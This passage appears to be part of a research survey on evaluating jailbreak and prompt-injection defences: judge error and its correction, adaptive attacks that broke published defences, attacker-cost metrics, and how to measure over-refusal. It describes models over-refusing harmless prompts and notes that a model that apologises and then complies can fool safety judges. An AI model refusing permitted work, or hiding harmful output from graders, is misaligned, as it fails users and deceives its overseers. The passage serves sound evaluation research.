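Some of the 0.83 in the resampling experiment may not come from repetition, because many of the test prompts weren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. With no attack, they reported an ASR between 0.31 and 0.52 depending on the model, and as high as 0.94 in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that don't violate the policies under any reasonable reading. The adult-content category, for example, includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites charge subscribers.

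They also checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One request clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Several requests begin with "Can you" and name no candidate or campaign, so a model could reasonably reply that it can help and ask for details. The one clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-written messages, and Llama 3 refused it. Chu and colleagues had concluded from these requests that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded over 80% of the time despite OpenAI's ban on political uses.

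Harmless prompts in a jailbreak test set make defences that over-refuse look better. Suppose 20 of 100 test prompts are harmless and the judge counts every answer as a successful attack. A defence that blocks the 80 harmful requests and answers the 20 harmless ones gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, while one that refuses everything gets 0%. Without the harmless prompts, both would get 0%, and the over-refusal test could then show which one is usable.

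### When the judge makes mistakes

Even with good prompts and equal budgets, the judge can distort the measured success rate. Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that a perfectly reliable expert would count as successful attacks. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those successful attacks that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

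Out of 100 responses, 100α are real successes, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. The other 100(1 − α) are failures, and it counts a fraction FPR of those. The ASR to expect, averaged over many repetitions of the test, is therefore

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true success rate and the judge is equally accurate on both. The rates below reproduce their result.

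| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

For system A, the judge counts 38 of the 50 real successes and 8 of the 50 failures as successes, a total of 46. For system B, it counts 45 and 15, a total of 60. System A looks 14 percentage points safer, though the attacks work equally often on both. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that the judge has the same overall accuracy on each.

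If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the expected gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With system B's rates, a true gap of ten points would shrink to six, but the better system would still score better.

The judge's false positives matter most for strong defences. If 1% of attacks truly succeed and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the expected measured attack success rate is about 5.9%, and most of it is judge error. A perfect defence would still score 5%. With such a judge, a reported improvement from 6% to 5% might mean that the defence eliminated successful attacks, or it might be noise.

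Repeated attempts also produce more false positives. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the same formula gives a 98% chance that it flags at least one in 392. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no attack. With one response per request, all three judges gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 responses per request, a search for refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier 80%, and a language model grading the content 50%. One of the researchers read the responses and put the rate at roughly 42%. So the model did sometimes comply when asked again, but the refusal search gave more than twice the researcher's estimate, partly because it counted incoherent text as compliance.

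### How a defence can change the judge's errors

A defence may change the style or length of a model's responses as well as their content. A safety-trained model might put a warning before an answer, an output filter might cut the answer short, and strong steering might garble it. If the judge reacts to these changes, its TPR and FPR will differ between the defended and undefended models.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the text around a response. They took 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals, added one of several fixed passages before or after each, and gave the results to eight judges. When a sentence of refusal came before the unchanged harmful text, 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts changed to "safe". Its verdicts varied on only 0.5% of responses when it judged the same unaltered text repeatedly. With this judge,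 a defence that taught a model to apologise and then comply would seem to stop about a fifth of the attacks.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the judge. The same sentence changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. A different added passage changed 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's verdicts, while no passage changed more than 1.2% for another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The effect also depended on which model wrote the response. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 39% of the harmful responses from Vicuna and 26% of those from Llama 2, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Passages that altered only the tone, without making any new claim, had much less effect, at most 2.1% on average for any language-model judge.

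Restyling a response can also change how automated judges classify it. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses as bullet points, news or stories. The rewriting had almost no effect on human judgements, but bullet points made the automated judges slightly more accurate, and the story style led some of them to label unsafe responses as safe. Llama Guard instead labelled more safe responses as unsafe, with a false positive rate six percentage points higher on the stories.

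Response length also seems to affect ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding from the benchmark HarmBench that it falls as models write longer responses. They think judge error is a likelier cause than the extra text, since adding sentences to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. They also cite a case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive refusals for compliance, an error that was rare with other models. Both findings predate current models, but a new defence could easily cause a similar problem.

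### Recent tests of judges

The worst result for judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Results varied with the attack and the model. On responses to plain harmful requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold didn't help much. For Llama's responses, the AUROC of another judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks, where 0.5 is chance.

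These figures show that judges are poor at checking each other's positive verdicts, which are the ones that make up an ASR. They don't show that judges are right only half the time in an ordinary evaluation, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. None of the models had an added defence, and the paper warns that defences such as Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce meaningless text in place of harmful content, could make judging even harder.

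Taking a vote among several judges may not solve the problem. In the same study, judges were sometimes wrong even when nearly all of them agreed. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that all eight of their judges agreed on only 55.5% of the unaltered responses. One of the eight was a crude keyword search, so a panel of only language models would have agreed more often. The model rated safest also varied by judge.

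Better instructions reduce some errors. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini shorter instructions, which told it to ignore tone and disclaimers and grade only the usable harmful content, the share of verdicts that the refusal sentence changed fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. But instructions can also cause errors. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the policies given to judges of AI agents without altering the meaning. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the ordinary variation between runs, and between 18% and 43% of all the changes were in unambiguous cases. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judge models and found that they mostly kept to their own definition of unsafe, even when their instructions gave another. It may therefore be easier to get a judge to ignore a refusal sentence than to get it to apply an operator's particular policy.

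### Correcting an ASR with human labels

If people label some of the responses, researchers can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR and work backwards. Solving the formula for expected ASR for the true rate gives

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For system A above, this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample.

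In one of their examples, a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. If that judge measures an ASR of 30%, the corrected estimate is zero, because false positives alone would produce 30%. Even with unlimited test responses, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide takes about 200 human labels. Their formula also shows that when few attacks succeed, most of the uncertainty from labelling comes from the FPR, so most labels should go to failed attacks.

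The labelled sample has to include responses that the judge did not flag, because otherwise it can't show how many successes the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are harmful. This removes false positives but can't restore the successes that the judge missed. On one small model, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after this correction. That attack draws up to 10,000 responses per goal, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. A correction for single responses may not fit an ASR that counts any success within K attempts. Nguyen and colleagues advise checking the whole procedure, including how it picks one response from many.

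Labels from one system may not be suitable for correcting another system's score. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the labelled sample and the test contain different proportions of successes, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a case where these rates differ, using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3's true score was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but a judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind.

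The judge's TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this quantity, so a small value magnifies any error. With separate labels for each model, the same formula gave a difference close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method starts from the success rate in each model's labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true lead.

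Fiedler studied models answering exam questions, but the jailbreak studies also found that judge error varies between models and attacks, so applying the same correction to different defences is risky too. Researchers comparing two defences should label a sample of responses from each, report the judge's TPR and FPR for each defence, and make a weaker claim if TPR and FPR are close together for either one. The labels reduce bias but add sampling error, which matters when the difference between defences is small.

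### Successes that don't help the attacker

Even when a judge correctly decides that a model complied, we may learn little about whether the answer was any good. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, people labelled a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. Checking the quality of truly harmful answers is hard because it takes expertise and a version of the model without safety training.

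Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse school mathematics or biology questions, used attacks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. For one test they reworded mathematics problems to sound dangerous, so that a model's existing safety training would block them. In total they tested eight attacks on five benchmarks. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost when an attack succeeds:

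$$\text{Jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy when the attack succeeds}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The largest drop in accuracy was 92%, in mathematics. In one test, an attack reduced the share of grade-school problems that Llama 3.1 70B got right from 93.9% to about 8%, a relative drop of 91%. Other attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, while the loss of accuracy across attacks ranged up to 26%. A standard ASR would count correct and useless answers equally as successes.

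Two defences with equal ASRs could therefore leave attackers with answers of very different quality, if one lets through only attacks that confuse the model and the other only attacks that leave its abilities intact. But operators shouldn't rely on attacks making the answers worse. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, but more recent evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 attacks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would, so the losses are smaller than they would be with a single phrasing.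 Accuracy fell more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Under the strongest attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%, and they advise developers not to rely on this loss of accuracy, known as the jailbreak tax, when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

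## How hard must the attacker try before a robustness score means anything?

Most defence papers use static attacks, which the researchers fix in advance without regard to the defence. Testing every defence on the same list of attack prompts can be unfair, because the list may suit one defence much better than another. A defence that stops the whole list may still fail against an adaptive attack, which the attacker tailors to that defence.

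### Why the same attack list is not the same test

Attack prompts circulate for years, and developers use them to train models, fit guards and write safety prompts. The wording of RPO, a safety prompt, was optimised against existing attacks. A defence tuned this way can do well on a public list of attacks by recognising familiar ones, without being much better at stopping new attacks.

A list of attacks can favour a defence even if its developers never saw the list. SmoothLLM, for example, works best against attacks that fail when a few characters change. In an invented example, defence P lets through 5% of these fragile attacks and 90% of sturdier ones, while defence Q lets through 40% of each kind. P would score better than Q on a list containing only fragile attacks.

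| Attacks used | ASR, defence P | ASR, defence Q |
|---|---|---|
| 80 fragile, 20 sturdy | 22% | 40% |
| 20 fragile, 80 sturdy | 73% | 40% |
| Only the kind that works best | 90% | 40% |

Defence P can score better or worse than defence Q depending on the mix of attacks tested, and the mix in a public list may not resemble what attackers will choose. An attacker who learns that sturdy attacks work on P has no reason to send it any other kind.

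*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, on 200 harmful goals with up to ten queries per goal. The extra training cut the success rate of the PAIR attack from 98% to 75%, and that of a set of fixed templates from 86% to 83%. But it raised the success rate of GCG, an attack that needs the model's weights, from 36% to 67%. A researcher who tested with only one of these attacks could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether the training makes the model more robust to the others.

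### Letting the attack adapt

Researchers could instead tailor an attack to each defence, but then the score depends partly on their skill. A tester who is good at bypassing guards but inexperienced at attacking steering will make steering look stronger than it is.

Testers usually set the same limits on what the attacker can see (the model's weights, its scores or only its replies) and on the resources the attacker can use. Each attack method may adapt within those limits, and the testers report the highest ASR that any method reaches.

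By this rule, the ordinary Qwen model has an ASR of 98% and the safety-trained one 83%, so the extra training helped, though by less than it appears to under PAIR alone. Judge errors and chance aside, the worst measured ASR can only understate a defence's weakness, because a real attacker may think of an attack that the tester didn't try. A tester who gives up early also gets a low figure. The rule makes testers state the limits of their tests, but it doesn't fully solve the problem that results depend on the tester's skill.

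In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences using four kinds of adaptive attack. Three were automated, based on gradients, reinforcement learning and search, and the fourth came from more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the kind they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

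| Defence | Kind | Tested against | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Prompt change | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt change | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Guard | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
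| PIGuard | Guard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 95% |

The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on a static benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching using the same benchmark's static attacks.

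Only two of the twelve tests covered jailbreak defences. The other ten covered prompt injection, in which the user is honest and an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material the model reads for the user, to make the model act against that user. The two kinds of defence have much in common, but a system can't deal with prompt injection by refusing everything, because it still has to finish the user's task.

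Readers also can't use the table to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's own test procedure, so the tasks differ from row to row, and they warn against comparing the numbers. PIGuard's 71% may mean that it is a better guard, or only that this attack was less suited to it.

Some of the differences come from how much the attacker knew about the defence. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of its design and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The attacker also saw each guard's confidence score after every try, which an operator could withhold. Security researchers normally give the attacker full knowledge because designs leak, but a comparison should do so for every defence or for none.

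On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded on 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. An automated attack can therefore miss weaknesses that people find. The result doesn't show that a typical person beats the search, because it combines all the participants' successes.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller gap between static and adaptive tests. They compared the most successful static and adaptive attacks on each of seven prompt-injection defences. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the rise may not come from adaptation, because the static figure covers 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks ran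 on only 40 that they selected as vulnerable. Running the adaptive attacks on every case would have taken too many resources.

Their results also show how much a robustness score depends on the tester. Adaptive attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign in this study, while Nasr and colleagues reached 71%, 95% and 96% against the same three defences. The base models and test cases differed too, so the testers' skill and budget may explain only part of the difference. Still, a defence paper reporting 50% as its worst case would have been far too optimistic.

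### Measuring effort instead of success

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. They don't consider a defence truly secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks take a lot of effort could protect a system as well as making them fail. Older fields of computer security already measure the effort needed to break a system, which they call the "work factor".

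A defence that makes jailbreaks hard to find protects more if attackers need a new search for every harmful answer, because the effort will put many people off. If a jailbreak is reusable, one person can find it and post it online, and everyone else can use it without searching until the developer fixes it.

The simplest measure of effort is the number of attempts, but an attempt with one attack can take far more computation than an attempt with another. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore plot success against the total computation used, and report how much an attack needs to succeed on half the goals. If R(λ) is the share of goals broken within λ queries and C(λ) the average computation used by then,

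$$C_{50\%} = \min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda)\ge 50\%\,\}.$$

For the two Qwen models, in trillions of calculations:

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | Not reached in ten queries | 189.0 |

The safety training raised the computation PAIR needs by 43%, but raised the computation the templates need by only 16%. Because an attacker can use whichever attack needs the least computation, which is the templates on both models, that attack matters most to an operator concerned with how much computation an attacker needs. Comparisons between models of different sizes are harder to interpret, because the measured computation includes running the target model, and a bigger model uses more for every reply whether or not it is better defended.

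*TRACE* (2026) has a measure that works with any unit of effort. It divides the average effort spent per goal by the ASR, which gives the cost per successful jailbreak, and then divides that by the cost for the undefended model:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{average effort per goal}}{\text{ASR}}, \qquad \text{robustness index} = \frac{\text{cost with the defence}}{\text{cost without it}}.$$

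An index of 20 means that each success takes twenty times as much effort as it would against an undefended model, but the index depends on when the attacker gives up. Suppose the attacker achieves every goal on the first attempt against the undefended model, while a defence blocks every attempt at 80 of 100 goals and none at the other 20. If the attacker gives up on a goal after 10 attempts, the average is 8.2 attempts per goal, and each success takes 8.2 / 0.2 = 41 attempts, so the index is 41. If the attacker gives up after 100 attempts, the index is 401. The defence is the same in both cases, so comparisons need the same stopping point.

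Hours of expert work are a more realistic measure of an attacker's effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the earlier system took 10 minutes to break using a publicly known vulnerability. The later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The attack success rate would not show this difference, because the attacks worked about equally well once found.

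AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no verdict would not have distinguished them. The hours of work needed to find a jailbreak do, but only roughly, because each figure depends on luck and on who did the work. The ratio of 40 comes from one search per system and applies only to biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, gives about five hours for biological requests on one model, and AISI reports that other kinds of request often take much less time.

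### The price of a reliable jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which measures an attacker's effort in dollars. The team collected 67 known attack techniques and combined them in 1,500 ways, 1,000 at random and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They ran the same combinations against each model, using 360 harmful goals divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

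Testing ran in three stages to save money. A combination first had to work on at least half of 8 goals in one domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Combinations that passed both stages were tested on all 72 goals in the domain, and any that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak. The costs in the table are for random search.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random | Found among 500 expert | Average cost of finding one |
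|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The averages divide the total spent by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker who needs only one would pay:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per combination} \times \text{combinations tried}.$$

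This attacker tries each combination on 8 goals, then continues with the promising ones until each has had 103 attempts. If 10% look promising, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. The estimate also allows for near-duplicates, since ten variations on one idea give an attacker fewer independent chances than ten different ideas.

The choice of estimate can change which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24, the lowest for any of its domains. In the estimate for a single jailbreak, however, cyber costs $206, more than the $102 for chemical threats. The order of the models changes less. Without the quick first check, the typical cost per domain rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini, but Grok is still cheaper to break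 than Gemini, and Claude and GPT still cost more than both.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, because nobody found a jailbreak whose cost could be measured. If none of n random combinations works, the share of all combinations that work is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence), or 0.3% for 1,000 combinations. An attacker would then have to try more than 300 on average, and Timm and colleagues convert a bound of this kind into dollars. Claude and GPT have the same bound, as do Grok and Gemini for biological threats, so it can't show which of them is stronger. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised the bound.

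When FAR.AI reports that a model "held", it means no combination reached 75% in any domain, so the model may still have given some harmful answers. The test also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies because they would have cost too much to run at this scale, though Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. The test used only harmful requests, so a model could hold by refusing far too much.

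The judge's errors made the 75% bar harder to reach. On 600 human-labelled responses, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect attack would be expected to score only 67%. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of robustness than the zeros in other domains. FAR.AI's announcement doesn't account for this absence when it describes the $58 attack as working in every domain.

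The leaderboard also provides some evidence that a more skilled tester would have lowered Grok's and Gemini's scores without much changing the ranking of their weak points. The expert's combinations succeeded more often than the random ones, but both sets exposed nearly the same weak points across the five domains on the two models (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). This may not hold for stronger models, where none of the known techniques worked and a skilled attacker would have to invent new ones.

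### The chance that one attempt works

The security company Gray Swan measures a smaller unit of success. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, for 54 models as of early December 2026. It covers requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and these are the figures for three models from November:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
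|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These models are newer than the ones FAR.AI tested, and the two measures could give different results even on the same model. A model that fails occasionally, on scattered requests, would have a failure rate of a few percent here and still hold up on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which counts only reliable, reusable attacks. Over 50 independent attempts, a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would give an attacker about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once, and a 5.7% chance per attempt would give about 95%.

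Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a defence to them. It gets its attacks from public competitions where people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 contest, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Those rates aren't comparable with the ones in the table, because contestants choose their own attacks and learn from their failures. A model can have a low rate in a contest because it is strong, or because people sent many exploratory messages before finding an attack that worked.

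### Whether adaptive tests are worth the cost

Adaptive testing is expensive, especially when people do it. A month-long contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute paid $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 succeeded. The company's relaunched contest offers $300,000 (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Few academic groups could pay for a contest like this each time they propose a defence. Even the automated attacks were too expensive for He and colleagues to run on more than a tenth of their cases.

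Adaptive tests are also hard to repeat, because a second group of contestants would try different attacks, and attackers who have read about last year's successes start with an advantage. A static list of attacks gives nearly the same test every time. The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry consortium, describes a benchmark built on such a list. It measures a system's safety without attacks, applies publicly known jailbreaks, and reports the drop in safety, which it calls the Resilience Gap. An operator could run such a test after every update to see whether anything had become worse.

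If a defence fails a static test, that is enough to reject it without trying an adaptive attack. *Security Stress Test* reports that in May 2026, FAR.AI's testers tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, unchanged, on the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It still worked, which shows that the newer model's safeguards are weak.

Passing a static test is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Small differences between high scorers on a static test are therefore poor evidence of which would last longer against a determined attacker. Because static tests take little effort, it makes sense to run them on every defence first, drop the ones that fail badly, and divide the budget for adaptive attacks equally among the rest.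 There is still no standard for the size of that budget. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. Until there is a standard, researchers who report a worst-case attack success rate should also report the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the computation or money spent and the hours of human work.

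## How is lost capability measured, and how is it told apart from over-refusal?

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to balance a chemical equation and give the result on one line. A chatbot with a jailbreak defence might refuse, get the equation wrong, or get it right but add paragraphs of warnings. Many tests report a single accuracy figure that counts both the refusal and the wrong answer as failures. The correct answer with warnings may also count as a failure, depending on the program that marks it.

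### Separating refusals from wrong answers

If refusals score zero, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{share answered} \times \text{accuracy on those answered}.$$

Suppose a base model answers every question and gets 80% right. One operator adds a guard that blocks 5% of harmless questions. Another retrains the model, which still answers everything but makes more mistakes.

| System | Share answered | Accuracy on those answered | Measured accuracy |
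|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| With the guard | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Retrained | 100% | 76% | 76% |

The two defended systems have the same score but need different repairs and affect users differently. Raising the guard's threshold, or training it on more harmless examples, could recover the four lost points, because the model behind it hasn't changed. The retrained model has no threshold to raise, so its developer would need different training data or a gentler training method. A user who gets a refusal from the guard knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a wrong answer from the retrained model may believe it.

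The guard's row assumes that the blocked questions are as hard as the others. Suppose it blocks 50 of 1,000 questions, and the base model would have got only 20 of those 50 right. Measured accuracy falls to 78%, but accuracy on the answered questions rises to 82.1%, although the model is no better than before. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports uneven refusals in a test of whether models could tell stand-ins for toxins from harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to screen 71 of the 100 toxin stand-ins and 18 of the 100 harmless sequences, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. Each model's error rates therefore cover only the sequences it screened, about half of the set.

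Researchers can tell lost capability apart from over-refusal by running the base model and the defended system on the same questions. They then take the questions the base model got right and count how many the defended system refused and how many it answered incorrectly. The fall in the score is the sum of those two counts, minus the number of questions that only the defended system got right.

Formatting adds another factor. If the marking program accepts only answers in a set format, then

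$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{share answered} \times \text{share readable} \times \text{accuracy on readable answers},$$

where the share readable is a share of the answered questions. A score far below chance usually means that one of the first two factors is low. On a four-option test, a model that guesses in the right format scores about 25%, so a score of 3% can't come from lost knowledge alone.

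### What each kind of test can detect

| Kind of test | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exam and mathematics sets, such as MMLU and MATH-500 | Lost knowledge and reasoning | Most over-refusal, since few questions sound dangerous |
| Instruction-following tests, such as IFEval | Wrong format or length, and other failures a program can check | Factual errors in a correctly formatted answer |
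| Preference win rates, such as AlpacaEval | Answers that are correct but less useful | Errors the judge doesn't notice |
| Boundary sets, such as XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusals of innocent requests that sound harmful | Poor answers, and refusals of everyday requests |

A preference win rate is how often a judge prefers one system's answer to another's on the same request. A refusal and a clumsy answer both tend to lose, so a defence could have lowered the win rate by causing either. Comparing only the requests that both systems answered gives a better measure of answer quality.

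XSTest has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *OR-Bench* (2024) has 80,000 prompts, a harder subset of about 1,300 and a separate set of toxic requests. It scores the full set by searching responses for refusal phrases, and uses GPT-4 to judge responses to the hard and toxic prompts. On samples from two models, the two methods differed by only 1.2% and 2.4%.

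Tests of over-refusal need unsafe prompts as well as safe ones because a model that rarely refuses anything will do well on the safe ones. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, first gave 19 models 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Seven refused between 9% and 73% of the time. If one of those seven seldom refuses legitimate research questions, that may be because its safeguards are weak.

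Evaluations should report the rate of refusing safe prompts separately from the rate of answering unsafe ones. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines them into one XSTest error rate, weighted by the number of safe and unsafe prompts. Under this formula, a model that refuses everything has a 56% error rate, and one that answers everything has a 44% error rate. The formula also counts a partial refusal of a safe prompt as an error, whereas the paper's measure for FalseReject, another boundary set, gives credit for a safe partial answer.

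*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models on several of these sets in August 2026. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model refused, leaving out any that the provider's separate classifier blocked.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
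| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |

XSTest hardly separates these models any more. The two Gemini models refuse equally often on it, although one refuses almost three times as often as the other on OR-Bench's hard subset. XSTest can still detect when a defence makes a model much more cautious, but it can show little further improvement.

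The classifier stopped 17.4% of the hard OR-Bench prompts sent to Opus 5. Counting these blocks as refusals brings the total to 23.6% and moves Opus 5 from the lowest refusal rate to the fourth lowest. A block and a refusal are much the same to a user, so a comparison of whole systems should count both. A developer who wants to reduce over-refusal also needs the separate figures, because about three quarters of these refusals come from the classifier and retraining the model wouldn't affect them.

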